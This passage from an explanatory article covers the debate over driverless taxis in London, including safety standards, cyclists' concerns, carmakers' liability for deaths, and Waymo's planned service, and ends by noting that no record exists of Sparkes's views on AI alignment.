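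It also matters which human drivers automated vehicles are compared with. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at "careful and competent" drivers, which is stricter than average because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A software flaw can also affect every car in a fleet at once, whereas a distracted driver endangers only the people nearby. But one update can correct the whole fleet, and there is no similar fix for millions of careless drivers.

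Safety records from American cities may not carry over to London either. In Philip Ball's *Robotaxis*, Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of technology at University College London, points out that London has zebra crossings and no restrictions on jaywalking, and that its people may not accept behaviour that Americans tolerate. He also objects that, even if robotaxis were perfectly safe, a new fleet would put cars back into the centre of London after the city has spent two decades taking them out.

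Sparkes appears to have been a trustee of the London Cycling Campaign, and cyclists have a particular interest in the safety of driverless cars. In *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe*, another charity, Cycling UK, saw possible advantages, such as turning parking spaces into cycle lanes. But it wanted the government to require roads "much safer than they are now – not just safe enough", which would mean driverless cars had to be safer than human drivers.

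Carmakers could also be blamed for deaths, a problem Russell and colleagues had raised in 2015. They wrote that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. This is because the families of those who died would know whom to sue, while the people saved would never know it. Unless the law settles who pays, robotaxis could therefore be unprofitable even if they are safer than human drivers.

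Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, has held a launch event for its London service. The cycling news site road.cc reported that the transport minister Lilian Greenwood expected cars like Waymo's to make the city's roads safer and said the government was supporting operators through passenger pilots. Uber and Lyft said they were ready to bring their own robotaxis to Britain when the law allowed it. Cycling UK had doubted that the public could hire a driverless taxi as early as Waymo hoped. It is unclear whether ordinary passengers could do so by December 2026.

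No known article, post or interview records Sparkes's view on whether AI could cause human extinction or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. His report on the 2015 letter touched on both subjects, but the opinions in it were those of the signatories.
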